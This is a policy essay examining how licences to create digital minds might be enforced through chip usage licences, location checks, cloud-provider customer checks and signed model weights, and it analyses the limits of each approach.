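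Petrie's firmware scheme was supposed to avoid most of this delay, but two years after he proposed it, Ansari still listed hardware-enforced licences as requiring research. Petrie's technical estimate may still have been right, since manufacturers have little reason to restrict their own products unless a government demands it or offers something in return. As an incentive, he suggested letting manufacturers sell chips to customers whom export rules would otherwise exclude.

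### Location checks and the law

Governments and companies have made more progress in locating chips. A server in a known place sends a chip a message, which the chip signs and sends back. Because no signal can travel faster than light, a reply that arrives within two milliseconds proves that the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. Several servers can narrow down its position. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

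Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its location-checking software, Fleet Intelligence. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the aim is to prevent smuggling. *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the tool already covers more than 100,000 chips and uses signal delays and server data. Nvidia gave no starting date. *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, which is usually enough to identify the country a chip is in but not the building.

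The United States may soon make some form of tracking compulsory. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require the Commerce Department to ensure that advanced AI chips are tracked after export, through either location checks or inventory monitoring. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that on 3 December 2026 Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was necessary, agreed to attach the Act and two other export bills to the annual defence bill. As of 4 December the Act was not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

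Even if it passes, the Act will not create anything like a usage licence. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee approved in March. That version gives the Commerce Department a year to require a mechanism that allows "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted". Periodic inspections of a warehouse or data centre could satisfy this requirement. The quoted provision does not require a chip to stop working, and it covers only exported chips, so it would not affect a company that created minds in a Virginia data centre.

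The Act's history also suggests that going further would be hard. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, later said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could implement the requirements. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. If Foster is right, the main obstacle to tracking was political rather than technical, and a rule that could stop a customer's chips from working would probably meet much stronger resistance.

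Some of that resistance would be reasonable. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that compulsory location checks would add security weaknesses to the chips and the systems that depend on them. The argument is stronger for off-switches. Petrie acknowledges that someone who destroyed every copy of the authority's secret keys would permanently disable the chips, and that someone who stole the keys could issue unlimited licences. He recommends keeping backups in several places, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several parties to sign each licence together.

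### What the meter measures

A chip running at 1.7 GHz completes 1.7 billion clock cycles a second, or about 4.4 × 10¹⁵ in 30 days of continuous work. To permit a month's use, the authority would license roughly that many cycles.

Suppose this chip can run one digital mind at full speed. The mind's creator could run it all month, or use the same licence to run a hundred minds in turn, saving each one's state to disk when its turn ended. Each would then get a little over seven hours of chip time. The meter would reach zero at the same moment in both cases. The minds might not even need to take turns, because a chip that runs a language model can usually process many conversations at once.

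Petrie's security blocks count operations instead of ticks, which is a better measure of how much work the chip does, but they do not count minds either. If a mind needs *c* operations for each second of its experience and the licence allows *A* operations, the chip can support *A*/*c* seconds of experience in total. One mind could have all of that time, or *n* minds could have *A*/(*nc*) seconds each.

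Whether this is good enough depends on why a licence is required. If the aim is to limit total suffering, a limit on computation is useful, because ten minds that suffer for an hour each may be about as bad as one that suffers for ten hours. Bostrom and Shulman's view that two runs of a program produce twice the experience supports this. But Saad worries about how many individuals a state can protect, and the problems with voting and basic incomes also depend on the number of individuals, which a usage licence leaves almost entirely to the creator. Even the limit on total experience is uncertain, since nobody knows the value of *c* for any digital mind.

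The meter would also count down in the same way for a digital mind, a weather model or a video game. Petrie intended this, since he wanted only to turn chips on or off. He expected his scheme to be simpler than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia built into some of its products in 2021, because those had to distinguish one kind of work from another.

Software can sometimes make such distinctions. Ansari reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, using signs such as power consumption and network traffic. Those results come from data centres that cooperated, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against people who disguise their work. Identifying AI is also not enough to enforce a creation licence, because a weather model can be a neural network too, and a classifier could correctly label both it and a digital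 mind as AI.

### From a usage licence to a creation licence

The simplest addition would be an application form. Petrie suggests that the authority could ask chip owners who they are, where their chips are and what they intend to do with them. It could then give a usage licence to anyone with an ordinary purpose and require a creation licence from anyone who planned to run digital minds. This would work for honest creators, but a dishonest one could claim to be forecasting the weather and receive the same licence file as a real forecaster, and the chip would then run whatever the creator loaded.

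The authority would therefore need evidence of how owners used their chips. Petrie and Aarne describe an arrangement that could supply it, in which an owner gets a new usage licence only after auditors have received proof that earlier work followed the agreed rules. For digital minds, the proof could be an attestation, a signed report by the chip about what software it is running. Auditors would compare it with the creation licence and refuse the next month's allowance if the two did not match. A guarantee processor could also block unapproved programs before they started, if it could reliably recognise the approved ones.

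Approving a program still would not limit how many copies of it run. To enforce a limit, the approved software would have to record every time an instance started, stopped or copied itself, and the hardware would have to make the record hard to falsify. The count would also have to cover whole groups of chips, because a large mind might run on dozens of them, though a single chip might also run dozens of small minds. Petrie and Aarne work through the related problem of counting the operations in a training run that uses many chips. But according to Ansari, as of April 2026 the security features on AI chips that could support a record of instances did not yet work for programs that span several chips.

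The authority would also want to know that a creator was not running undeclared minds. FlexHEG could in principle support this claim by accounting for all of a chip's computation. If the declared programs explain every operation, no computation is left for an undeclared mind. This seems to be the best answer to the example of the hundred minds, but it would require an account of all the owner's computing, including work unrelated to digital minds.

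Most existing research concerns training, but a creation licence would mainly have to cover *inference*, the use of finished models, because that is when instances run. Someone who downloads a trained model and starts a mind from it may do no training at all, so a licence that applied only to large training runs would not cover them. Ansari writes that nobody has yet produced a comprehensive framework for governing the compute used for inference.

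None of these additions provides the test that Birch found lacking for language models, so the authority would need another way to decide which programs to cover. It could keep a list of programs that need a creation licence, or it could require a licence for every program above a certain size. A list would miss programs that officials had never examined, while a size limit low enough to catch small minds would burden many people who did not intend to create one. Ansari describes a similar problem in AI safety, where a compute limit strict enough to stop small but dangerous models would disrupt much harmless academic and commercial work.

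### Tampering, old chips and foreign chips

Compute governance researchers mostly worry about projects that need thousands of chips. Petrie aims to stop unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips by opponents such as a secret project with a $1 billion budget. Ansari accepts that a state with a specialised laboratory could defeat the protections on an individual chip by editing its circuits, but considers it implausible that anyone could afford to do this to thousands. He argues that breakable hardware is good enough if cheating costs more than complying, or if states that tamper leave evidence for inspectors to find.

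This reasoning is weaker for digital minds, because one mind might need only one chip. A hobbyist or a cruel person with a single modified chip could create an unlicensed mind, and could keep creating more, a few at a time, as long as the chip worked. If the purpose of a creation licence is to protect every digital mind, as LaFollette wanted to protect every child, the security standards in this research are too low. They are much better suited to preventing mass production, because a creator going from a thousand minds to a billion would have to modify a great many chips one by one.

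Older chips cause a similar problem. Chips with FlexHEG would take an estimated 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace older ones in the most advanced AI development, but the older chips would still work after that. Their owners might sell them cheaply, and a creator who cared little about speed could run minds on them for years. A firmware update could bring some of them into the system, but only if their owners installed it. Petrie suggests incentives such as making the update a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future purchases. These would work best on large companies and hardly at all on someone who bought a used chip for cash.

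More efficient algorithms would weaken the system even if every chip had a licence. Each year developers need less computation to reach a given level of performance. If the same happens with digital minds, *c* falls, and a licence that once allowed enough computation for one mind might later allow enough for ten. The authority could reduce allowances to compensate, but that would also cut the computation available to the weather forecaster, whose software may not have improved at the same rate. Greater efficiency would also let digital minds run on cheaper processors that no licensing law covered.

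Finally, the system depends on chipmakers cooperating. This is feasible for now because TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States dominate advanced manufacturing, and few others could supply a creator with chips that lacked the controls. Ansari expects this advantage to shrink. China is investing heavily in its own chip industry, though experts disagree about whether it is a few years behind or much further. Strict controls could speed up the change by giving customers who dislike a foreign off-switch a reason to buy alternatives. China already objects strongly to the milder export measures in the defence bill (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

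Ansari estimates that chip manufacturing may stay concentrated for about as long as companies would need to develop and distribute the new hardware. A creation licence would probably take longer to put in place, because it also requires a way to identify programs and count instances. If countries outside the system began making comparable chips before then, a creator who could not get a licence at home could import unrestricted chips or move the work abroad, much as patients refused by a British clinic can travel to a country with looser rules.

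## Licences checked by cloud providers

Chips that enforce usage licences are probably years away, but a cloud provider can already shut off a customer's access. Many AI developers rent their chips because large data centres are expensive to build. If the law banned providers from running digital minds for anyone without a creation licence, these developers would have to get a licence or find chips elsewhere.

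In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in detail for giving providers this kind of role, though their concern is dangerous AI systems rather than digital minds. They point out that airlines already have to check passengers' identities and turn some away, and that banks have to watch for money laundering. Providers could likewise record how much computing each customer uses, check that customers follow the rules, and cut off those who don't.

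### How a provider might check a licence

Suppose a company wants to rent 40 chips to run 500 digital companions. The provider would first establish who the company is and who owns it, then ask what it plans to run. Because the plan involves digital minds, the provider would ask for the creation licence and confirm with the licensing authority that it is genuine and covers 500 instances of the company's model. The provider would then monitor the account. If the company's use grew far beyond what 500 companions should need, the provider could ask for an explanation, slow or suspend the service, or close the account.

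Nobody has set up a system for cloud providers to check licences to create digital minds, but Heim and colleagues think most of the steps are feasible. Providers already close accounts, and identity checks would probably work if they were rigorous. For risky customers, providers could copy banks, which sometimes commission intelligence reports and trace a company's ultimate owners.

Providers can carry out such thorough checks only because few customers need them. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips for months, but a digital mind might need only one, and no provider could investigate everyone who rents a single chip. Ansari describes a method that takes less work, proposed by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, in which providers add up each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fractions of a legal threshold. This could catch a company making minds on a huge scale, but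 not someone making one or two.

Like the application form that Petrie suggests, the procedure relies on customers to describe their plans accurately, so the provider would need a way to check those descriptions.

### What a provider can see

Cloud providers collect a lot of information for billing and maintenance, but they do not normally look inside their customers' programs. Heim and colleagues drew on interviews with providers and on companies' privacy policies to work out what information is available.

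| Information | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Often, by giving false details |
| Type and number of chips rented, and for how long | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers do | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
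| Code, data and training settings | No | Providers do not normally look |

A provider can learn from the first four rows who the customer is and how much computing the customer uses. It can probably also tell large-scale training from large-scale inference. A big training run keeps its chips busy at a fairly constant rate, sends data between them in regular patterns and exchanges little data with the internet. A chatbot service presumably looks different, since its traffic rises and falls with the number of users.

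None of this identifies the model. To do that, the provider would have to read the customer's code or data, which providers avoid unless they need to do it to keep their systems running or the law compels them. Heim and colleagues consider such routine access unacceptable, but conclude that providers cannot yet enforce rules about particular models without it. This is a serious gap for a creation licence, which would cover a particular model. The provider could confirm that the company was using 40 chips, but not that it was running the 500 companions it had declared.

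Confidential computing might fill part of this gap. The customer's program runs in a sealed area of the chip that the provider cannot read, and an attestation from the chip reveals only selected facts about the program. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that such attestations could show how much computing a developer had used or which deployments had taken place, without exposing trade secrets. A provider could then demand proof that a customer was running the licensed program. It would have to turn away anyone who withheld the proof, because the seal hides everything the customer chooses not to report. The paper lists protection against tampering and leaks as open research problems.

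### The source of the 95% figure

If providers cannot read programs, they have to infer from the outside what a program is doing. Ansari cites what seems to be the most encouraging result, that classifiers identified AI training with 95% accuracy. Ansari took this figure from Heim and colleagues, but the original experiment tested something narrower.

Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022) describe the experiment in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*. It used records from an MIT supercomputer, released for research by Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*. The researchers ran 3,430 jobs and labelled each one by hand. Every job trained a well-known neural network from one of ten families that process images, text or graphs such as molecules. The seven sensor readings from each chip included its level of activity,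 memory use, temperature and power consumption.

Weiss and colleagues cut each recording into 100 or 1,000 pieces and calculated the average or the variation of the readings in each piece. They then trained standard classifiers to identify the network from these numbers. The best classifiers were right at least 95% of the time on recordings not used in training, compared with 90% for the best classifier that used only one stretch of each recording.

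The classifiers told one kind of neural network from another. Every labelled job was AI training, so the results don't show whether the classifiers could tell training from other work, such as a weather simulation. Heim and colleagues mention similar accuracy in studies of other supercomputer work, including some that used only power consumption, so separating training from other work may well be feasible. But even a classifier that identified training perfectly would miss many digital minds, because they would come into existence when someone ran a finished model. The labelled data contained no jobs of that kind.

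Digital minds pose a further problem because researchers need correctly labelled examples to train a classifier, and there is no agreement on which programs are minds. A classifier might learn to recognise a particular model that officials had put on a list, but it could not determine whether the model belonged there.

The test conditions were also easier than those a provider would face. Weiss and colleagues used one cluster with one type of AI chip, and nobody tried to disguise a job. Some jobs ran on several chips, so the 3,430 jobs produced 19,481 recordings. The researchers split the recordings rather than the jobs between training and testing, so recordings from the same job could appear in both sets, which may have made the test easier.

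Accuracy also depended on timing in the earlier work by Tang and colleagues, where the most accurate method was right 93% of the time when it used a minute from the middle of each job, but only 82% when it used the first minute. They suspect that many jobs look alike at the start because they are all loading data. If the same is true of digital minds, a provider that relied on a classifier would usually recognise an unlicensed mind only after it had started running.

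### Ten minds among ten thousand workloads

Suppose a cloud provider had a detector that correctly classified 95% of programs that were digital minds and 95% of programs that were not. The provider uses it on 10,000 workloads (separate computing jobs), 10 of which contain an unlicensed mind.

On average the detector flags 9.5 of those 10. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,990 workloads, which is about 500. Fewer than 2% of the roughly 510 flags are therefore correct.

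More generally, suppose that a share *p* of workloads contain unlicensed minds, and that the detector flags a share *s* of those and a share *f* of the rest. The proportion of correct flags is then

*sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Here *p* is 0.001, *s* is 0.95 and *f* is 0.05. For half the flags to be correct, *f* would have to fall to about 0.001, or one innocent workload wrongly flagged in a thousand. Parental licensing has a milder version of this problem, because bad parents are much more common than unlicensed minds are in this example.

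A second check would help. If it were equally accurate and its mistakes were independent of the first detector's, about 9 real cases and 25 false ones would remain, so roughly a quarter of the flags would be correct. In practice the mistakes would probably overlap, because a harmless program that resembles a mind closely enough to trigger one detector is likely to trigger another.

The provider could reasonably treat a flag as a reason to ask questions. Suspending every flagged workload would interrupt about 500 innocent ones, or half a million at a large provider with ten million workloads and the same proportions. Heim and colleagues also worry about a 5% error rate, because a provider could mistakenly report an innocent customer to a regulator.

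### Landlords, clinics and pharmacists

A cloud provider could act before the mind exists, as a fertility clinic does, and could lose its own right to operate if it ignored the rules. But clinic staff knowingly create the embryo themselves, whereas a provider that rents out chips may know a customer's name and electricity use but not what the customer is running.

When a business pays an AI company for access to a chatbot, the AI company usually runs the model itself, so it knows which model it is running and can count the conversations. Heim and colleagues don't count such services as compute providers, though they say the same methods could help to regulate them. A creation licence would probably be easiest to enforce through these AI companies, because they could refuse to start more instances than the licence allowed.

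The company would be checking itself, since running the model makes it a creator too, and it earns money from each instance. Some of the largest AI developers, including Google and Meta, also own their data centres. Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover a company's internal use of its own chips. To enforce a creation licence, the authority would also need to inspect these companies directly, as Britain's regulator inspects clinics.

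An independent provider might have an easier job than a clinic in one respect, since it would not have to judge whether the creator was fit to create a mind. It could check the licence as a pharmacist checks a prescription, without repeating the doctor's diagnosis. This would leave less room for prejudice than the clinics' welfare check, except with flagged customers, because someone at the provider would have to decide whose explanation to believe.

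### American rules on cloud customers

The United States has been moving towards identity checks for cloud customers since 2021, for reasons unconnected with digital minds. In January of that year, Executive Order 13984 directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. Executive Order 14110, an October 2023 order on AI, called for reports on foreign customers who trained powerful models.

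The department proposed a rule in January 2024. According to BIS, its export control bureau, the rule would require providers and their foreign resellers to run customer identification programmes, and would let the department restrict malicious hackers' access. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, but the proposal kept part of its legal basis because its text also relies on the 2021 order (Justia, 2024). The consultation closed in April 2024, and Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* still listed no final rule in April 2026.

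Export controls have moved faster. A January rule (Federal Register, 2026) allows case-by-case approval of sales to China of some chips, including Nvidia's H200. The exporter must show that the buyer will check its customers' identities and keep out banned remote users, and must list remote users connected with eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. The Cloud Security Act, a milder bill introduced in June, would let providers report suspected misuse voluntarily, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (IANS, 2026).

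A stricter rule took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) presents it as a way to stop companies from avoiding limits on chip sales by using the chips remotely in a third country. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to supply "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China or certain other places. The threshold is 12 million units of processing performance, equal to about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Linked data centres count as one. Data centres that already supply such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

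A creation licence could borrow parts of this rule, which applies to data centres outside the United States and continues to apply after a chip is transferred. But the rule depends on who the customer is and how much computing they get. American companies are not its target, so a data centre could comply while running thousands of unlicensed minds for one. Heim and colleagues recommended extending identity and reporting duties to domestic customers, but only to those using enough computing to train the most advanced models.

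### Ways round the check

A creator could avoid notice by splitting its computing among several cloud providers, much as money launderers sometimes break a large payment into small ones that banks need not report. Splitting a training run this way is awkward because the chips have to exchange a lot of data, but separate minds need not exchange any. A creator could run 50 companions with each of ten providers, and would look like a small, ordinary customer to each.

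If a creator with a licence for 100 companions ran more by splitting them among providers, the authority could catch this by making every provider report the licence number and adding up the instances. A creator without a licence would have no number to report, so the authority would have to match customers' identities across providers, which the creator could hinder by using a different company name for each account. Heim and colleagues suggest measuring how fast customers compute as well as how much they compute in total, to catch people who train parts of one large model with several providers. This would be less useful against a collection of small minds, which could run without ever reaching a suspicious speed.

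A creator could also rent chips abroad. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, reports that Megaspeed International, a data centre company in Singapore, is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips. The November rule was partly a response to such arrangements, and a similar approach might help enforce creation licences abroad. A country that controls the supply of chips could require foreign data centres to check creation licences as a condition of buying the chips. This would work only while the data centres had no good alternative supplier.

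Finally, creators could avoid cloud providers by using their own machines. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, notes that free software already lets people run compressed versions of downloaded models on consumer hardware, where cloud providers can't monitor them. He argues that restrictions on AI models tend to push people towards private machines, foreign providers and smuggled chips, leaving officials able to see less than before. His evidence includes an American case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. This evidence shows that there are ways to evade restrictions, but not how many people would use them in response to a new one.

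Gomes expects that government subsidies for access to monitored clouds would keep more people within reach of inspectors. A licensing authority could similarly offer cheap computing to licensed creators. That might attract hobbyists and small companies, but it would hardly tempt someone who wanted to mistreat a digital mind in private.

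## Licences attached to signed model weights

A meter on a chip shows how much work the chip has done, and a cloud provider's records show who paid for it, but neither shows which model was running. Signed model weights could address this. If the licensing authority signed every set of weights it approved, and AI chips loaded only those weights, each chip would check the model itself, even in a private house where no cloud provider keeps records.

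### From approval to loading

Suppose a company wants permission to run a new model as a digital companion. The process might go like this.

1. The company gives the authority the weights and the software that will run them.
2. The authority examines the model and decides whether to approve it.
3. The authority puts the file through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, its fingerprint. Changing one number in the weights produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same one.
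4. The authority signs the fingerprint with its secret key, perhaps together with conditions such as an expiry date.
5. When a chip starts up, a feature called secure boot lets it run only approved system software.
6. Before loading a model, this software computes the fingerprint again and uses the authority's public key to check the signature. If the check fails, the chip does not load the model.
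7. The chip issues an attestation of which fingerprint it loaded, so that an inspector can check the model without seeing the weights.

Most of these steps use established techniques, but the refusal in step 6 is only a proposal. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) calls chips that would refuse forbidden work "compliance-locked". These chips would be built on secure boot. At present the manufacturer usually decides which system software a chip accepts, though it may be possible to transfer this power to another body by revoking the manufacturer's keys.

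Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way for governments to check large training runs and compared it to Apple's App Store. Apple's devices run only signed programs, and Shavit suggested that AI chips could likewise run only code that a trusted server had checked and signed. He wanted inspectors to know where in a chip's memory the weights were, so that the chip could take fingerprints of them during training. The server would sign the code but not the weights, and a signed program can open unsigned data. A photo app from the App Store will display any photo, and a signed program for running language models would run any weights unless its developers had made it check them first.

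Apple's security record is fairly encouraging. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, people often broke the restrictions on iPhones in the early and middle 2010s, but publicly known methods now work only on phones with software several years out of date. Other companies have done worse. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification.

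Even a secure chip might fail to identify weights, because they are just numbers. A creator could disguise an unapproved model as other data, such as weather readings, use a signed general-purpose program to load it, and restore it inside the chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that operators declare where in memory the weights will be, and that the system software check the declaration against the code and the movement of data, but it counts disguised weights as a remaining difficulty. Shavit wanted chips to take fingerprints of the weights at random moments, because a developer who knew the schedule could swap in permitted weights just beforehand. Large models are also split across many chips, so the authority would have to sign the pieces as well as the whole.

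Apple requires a signature on every program, so it does not have to recognise particular kinds. A licensing authority could do the same for AI chips, but a weather forecaster would then need the authority's approval for every new version of its software. The authority would also have to reject any program that could run other programs hidden in its data, which would rule out many of the flexible tools researchers use.

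### What signing and encryption do today

Developers already sign models, mainly to let users confirm that a download is genuine. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format for these signatures. A small separate file lists a fingerprint for each of the model's files, and one signature covers the whole list. The files can include configuration files and datasets as well as weights. Anyone can sign, including developers who vouch for themselves.

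Nvidia signs every model in its public catalogue this way. Its *Model Signature Verification* explains that users check the signature themselves by running a command, which prints an error message if the files have changed. The format doesn't stop anyone from skipping the command and running the model.

Encryption is a stronger control, because nobody can run weights that they cannot decrypt. Nvidia publishes a design for companies that run someone else's model on their own machines. The weights arrive encrypted, and a key server releases the key only after an attestation shows that nobody has tampered with the machine's hardware or software. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin as chip generations that support this kind of protection.

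A licensing authority could hold the decryption keys for approved models and so decide which machines ran them. But a creation licence has to keep unapproved models off every machine, and encryption can't do that because someone who trains a new model or downloads an unencrypted one needs no key.

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a prototype that comes closer. It was meant to let users confirm that the model answering them was the one an auditor had tested. The auditor's test and the company's model go into a sealed part of a cloud computer, which runs the test and publishes the score with the model's fingerprint. When the company later loads a model to serve users, the sealed part checks that model's fingerprint against the published one and aborts if they differ. With a creation licence in place of the test score, this would closely resemble step 6.

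The prototype was slow and expensive. It ran a small compressed version of Meta's Llama 3.1 at 1.84 tokens (pieces of words) a second and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. The uncompressed model on an ordinary AI chip ran at 202 tokens a second and cost $0.12 per 100,000. Much of the difference arose because the sealed computer had no AI chip. Schnabl and colleagues think a version with one might cost as little as five times the normal amount. The prototype also protects only users who ask for proof, and the company can still run any other model on any other machine.

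*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) proposes a secure weight module to protect models from theft by hostile states. The module would hold a model's weights and do all the computing with them inside a tamper-resistant case. The weights would go into a store that accepts data only once, and fixed circuits would keep them out of the memory used for inputs and outputs. If the authority controlled what went into that store, the module could run only models the authority had approved. But the complete module is probably several years from production, and creators could buy ordinary AI chips instead until manufacturers stopped selling them.

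### One signature, any number of minds

Every copy of a file has the same fingerprint, so a signature that permits one instance of a model permits any number of them. A licence that limits how many instances may be created would need another mechanism to enforce the limit.

A developer could tie each copy of the weights to a particular chip. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes licensing weights to a single device so that nobody can transfer them to another. Naskar (2026), in *TESSERA*, gives a detailed design for small devices such as phones. The developer encrypts the weights, then locks the decryption key so that only one device can recover it, and only for one approved application. Loading aborts if either is wrong. Naskar projects that this would use only 1.6% of the available memory bandwidth, but nobody has yet made the chip.

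In *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*, Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues (2024) tried to tie models to chips without special security hardware, by using quirks that chips already have. For example, they counted how many clock cycles a chip took to add numbers repeatedly, and used the count to scramble a model's weights. The scrambled model is useless on a chip with a different count. However, different products built around the same processor gave the same count, so this lock restricts a model to a type of chip rather than to one machine. The count also has at most 20 binary digits, so a computer could try all of the roughly one million possible values. Clifford and colleagues also describe stronger locks, but say that none of their methods is secure on its own.

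A good lock would limit how many minds could run at the same time. If a licence covered 40 chips that could together support 500 companions, the company could never run more than 500 at once, but it could create far more over time. Suppose that each conversation is a separate mind, as the "virtual instance" view implies, and that the average conversation lasts ten minutes. The company could then create 72,000 minds a day on those 40 chips.

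Limiting the total number of instances would require a reliable record of them, which usage licences also lack. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes chips that could form the basis of such a record by issuing a signed certificate for each piece of work and keeping a tally that the owner cannot reset. This would work only if the approved software could not run two minds under a single declared start, so the authority would have to examine the software as carefully as the weights.

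### Minds that learn

A signature suits a product that stays the same, but a digital mind may change. Developers often *fine-tune* a finished model, which means training it a little more on new material, and this changes its fingerprint. If a digital mind learned by adjusting its own weights, its fingerprint would change each time it learned. The next time someone tried to load it, a chip would treat it as unlicensed, even though it might be the same individual that the authority had approved the day before.

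The authority could approve a learning program as well as the original weights. The prototype by Schnabl and colleagues includes a simple version of this. Its sealed computer can hold only small models, so a company may first compress its model with a program that runs inside the sealed computer and publishes a record linking the old fingerprint to the new one. An approved learning program could similarly link each day's weights to the previous day's, forming an unbroken chain back to the original signature.

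The chain of fingerprints would show how the weights had changed, but not whether the change was good for the mind. Gekker and colleagues note that a fairly small number of training examples can remove a model's safeguards while leaving its abilities intact. If training can change conduct that easily, it might also make a contented mind miserable, and the fingerprints would not reveal this. The authority could control the training material too, but it would then be supervising the mind's education, which goes beyond licensing its creation.

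A secure weight module would be a drastic way to avoid the problem. Its store accepts data only once, so a mind inside it could never learn by changing its weights. This would simplify enforcement, but it would give every licensed mind a limitation that might make its life worse.

An AI system can learn without any change to its weights. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (Lin, Pao and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents use external memory to store whatever does not fit in their limited context window, the text that a model can take into account at one time. Two companions with identical weights could therefore have very different memories and personalities. One might remember years of friendship and the other years of abuse, and both would pass the signature check.

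A signature could cover the companion's initial instructions, because the common signing format allows a list of several files, but not memories that change with every conversation. This leaves a large gap, because how a mind's life goes depends on how people treat it as well as on how its developer made it. Parental licensing has a similar limitation, since an examiner who approves a parent cannot know what will happen at home, but the licence at least covers the person who will be responsible for the child. A signature on weights covers neither the creator nor the treatment, so the authority would have to combine it with a licence for the person or company running the mind.

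### Weights that are already public

The system depends on chips that check signatures, but people already run downloaded models on home computers that do not check them. These computers are often adequate because running a model requires much less communication between chips than training does. As Shavit warned, people can also copy the weights undetectably, and the authority cannot recall them.

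Shavit deliberately left this problem aside because he thought enforcing rules on every chip would mean policing personal computers, which he considered highly unacceptable. He wanted governments to control the training of dangerous models, before there was anything to copy. Controlling training would miss anyone who starts a digital mind from a finished model.

Attackers can extract weights that a company tries to keep private. Naskar recovered every weight of three small neural networks from a small Nvidia computer in which the main processor and the AI processor share memory, using only ordinary administrator privileges. People can also imitate a model without stealing it, by training a new one on its answers, and Gekker and colleagues regard this as an open problem even for a secure weight module. The imitation would have a new fingerprint and no signature, so a chip that checked signatures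 would not load it, but older chips without that check would.

Like usage licences, signed weights would therefore work best against mass production on the newest chips.

### What the authority must decide before it signs

A signature proves that the authority approved a file, but not that the approval was correct. If chips run only signed models, the authority has to judge whether each model is a digital mind, even when nobody intends it as one, and, if so, whether its life would go well.

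Bradley and Saad argue that present methods reveal almost nothing about what digital systems experience, if they experience anything. No theory of consciousness is generally accepted, and the candidates range from the view that even electrons are conscious to the view that human consciousness is an illusion. Behaviour is a poor guide because people can suffer without showing it, and each person can check the link between behaviour and experience only in their own case. Examining the circuits does not help either, just as examining an animal's neurons does not reveal what it feels. Machine learning also produces systems that even their developers understand poorly. Better tools for inspecting networks would improve that understanding, but an official who knew exactly what a network computed would still need a theory of consciousness to say whether it felt anything.

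Bradley and Saad's solution is to permit only those advanced systems whose experiences people can infer from their own. They adapt a thought experiment from David Chalmers in which surgeons replace a person's neurons one by one with chips that do exactly the same job, until the whole brain is silicon. Suppose that the silicon brain sees green where the person saw red. Then two neighbouring stages somewhere in the series must see noticeably different colours, and the surgeons could make an apple seem to flip from red to green by switching between them. Yet the person would insist that nothing had changed, because every part still did the same job. Bradley and Saad find it implausible that a rational person could miss such a change. They conclude that the silicon brain, if it is conscious at all, has experiences much like the original person's.

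An authority that adopted this test could approve some emulations of human brains, but would have to refuse nearly everything built by machine learning, including language models. Bradley and Saad admit that this is very restrictive and look for ways to relax it. Because the test includes the words "if it is conscious", the authority could use it to learn what an emulation's experiences would be like, but not whether it had any. An emulation that passed could suffer, since humans can. Bradley and Saad would therefore have someone monitor it and keep it out of the states that accompany suffering in humans. Signing its file would not achieve this. Brain emulations would also be awkward to sign, because their fingerprints would change constantly if, as seems likely, they learned as brains do, by changing their connections.

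The alternative to such a near-ban is to decide under uncertainty, as Birch's licence would. To see what this involves, suppose the authority thinks there is a probability *p* that a companion would be a mind with a life worse than no life at all. Let *h* be the harm of such a life, and *b* the benefit of the companion to its users if it isn't. Ignoring the value of any happy minds, the authority should refuse if

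*ph* > (1 − *p*)*b*.

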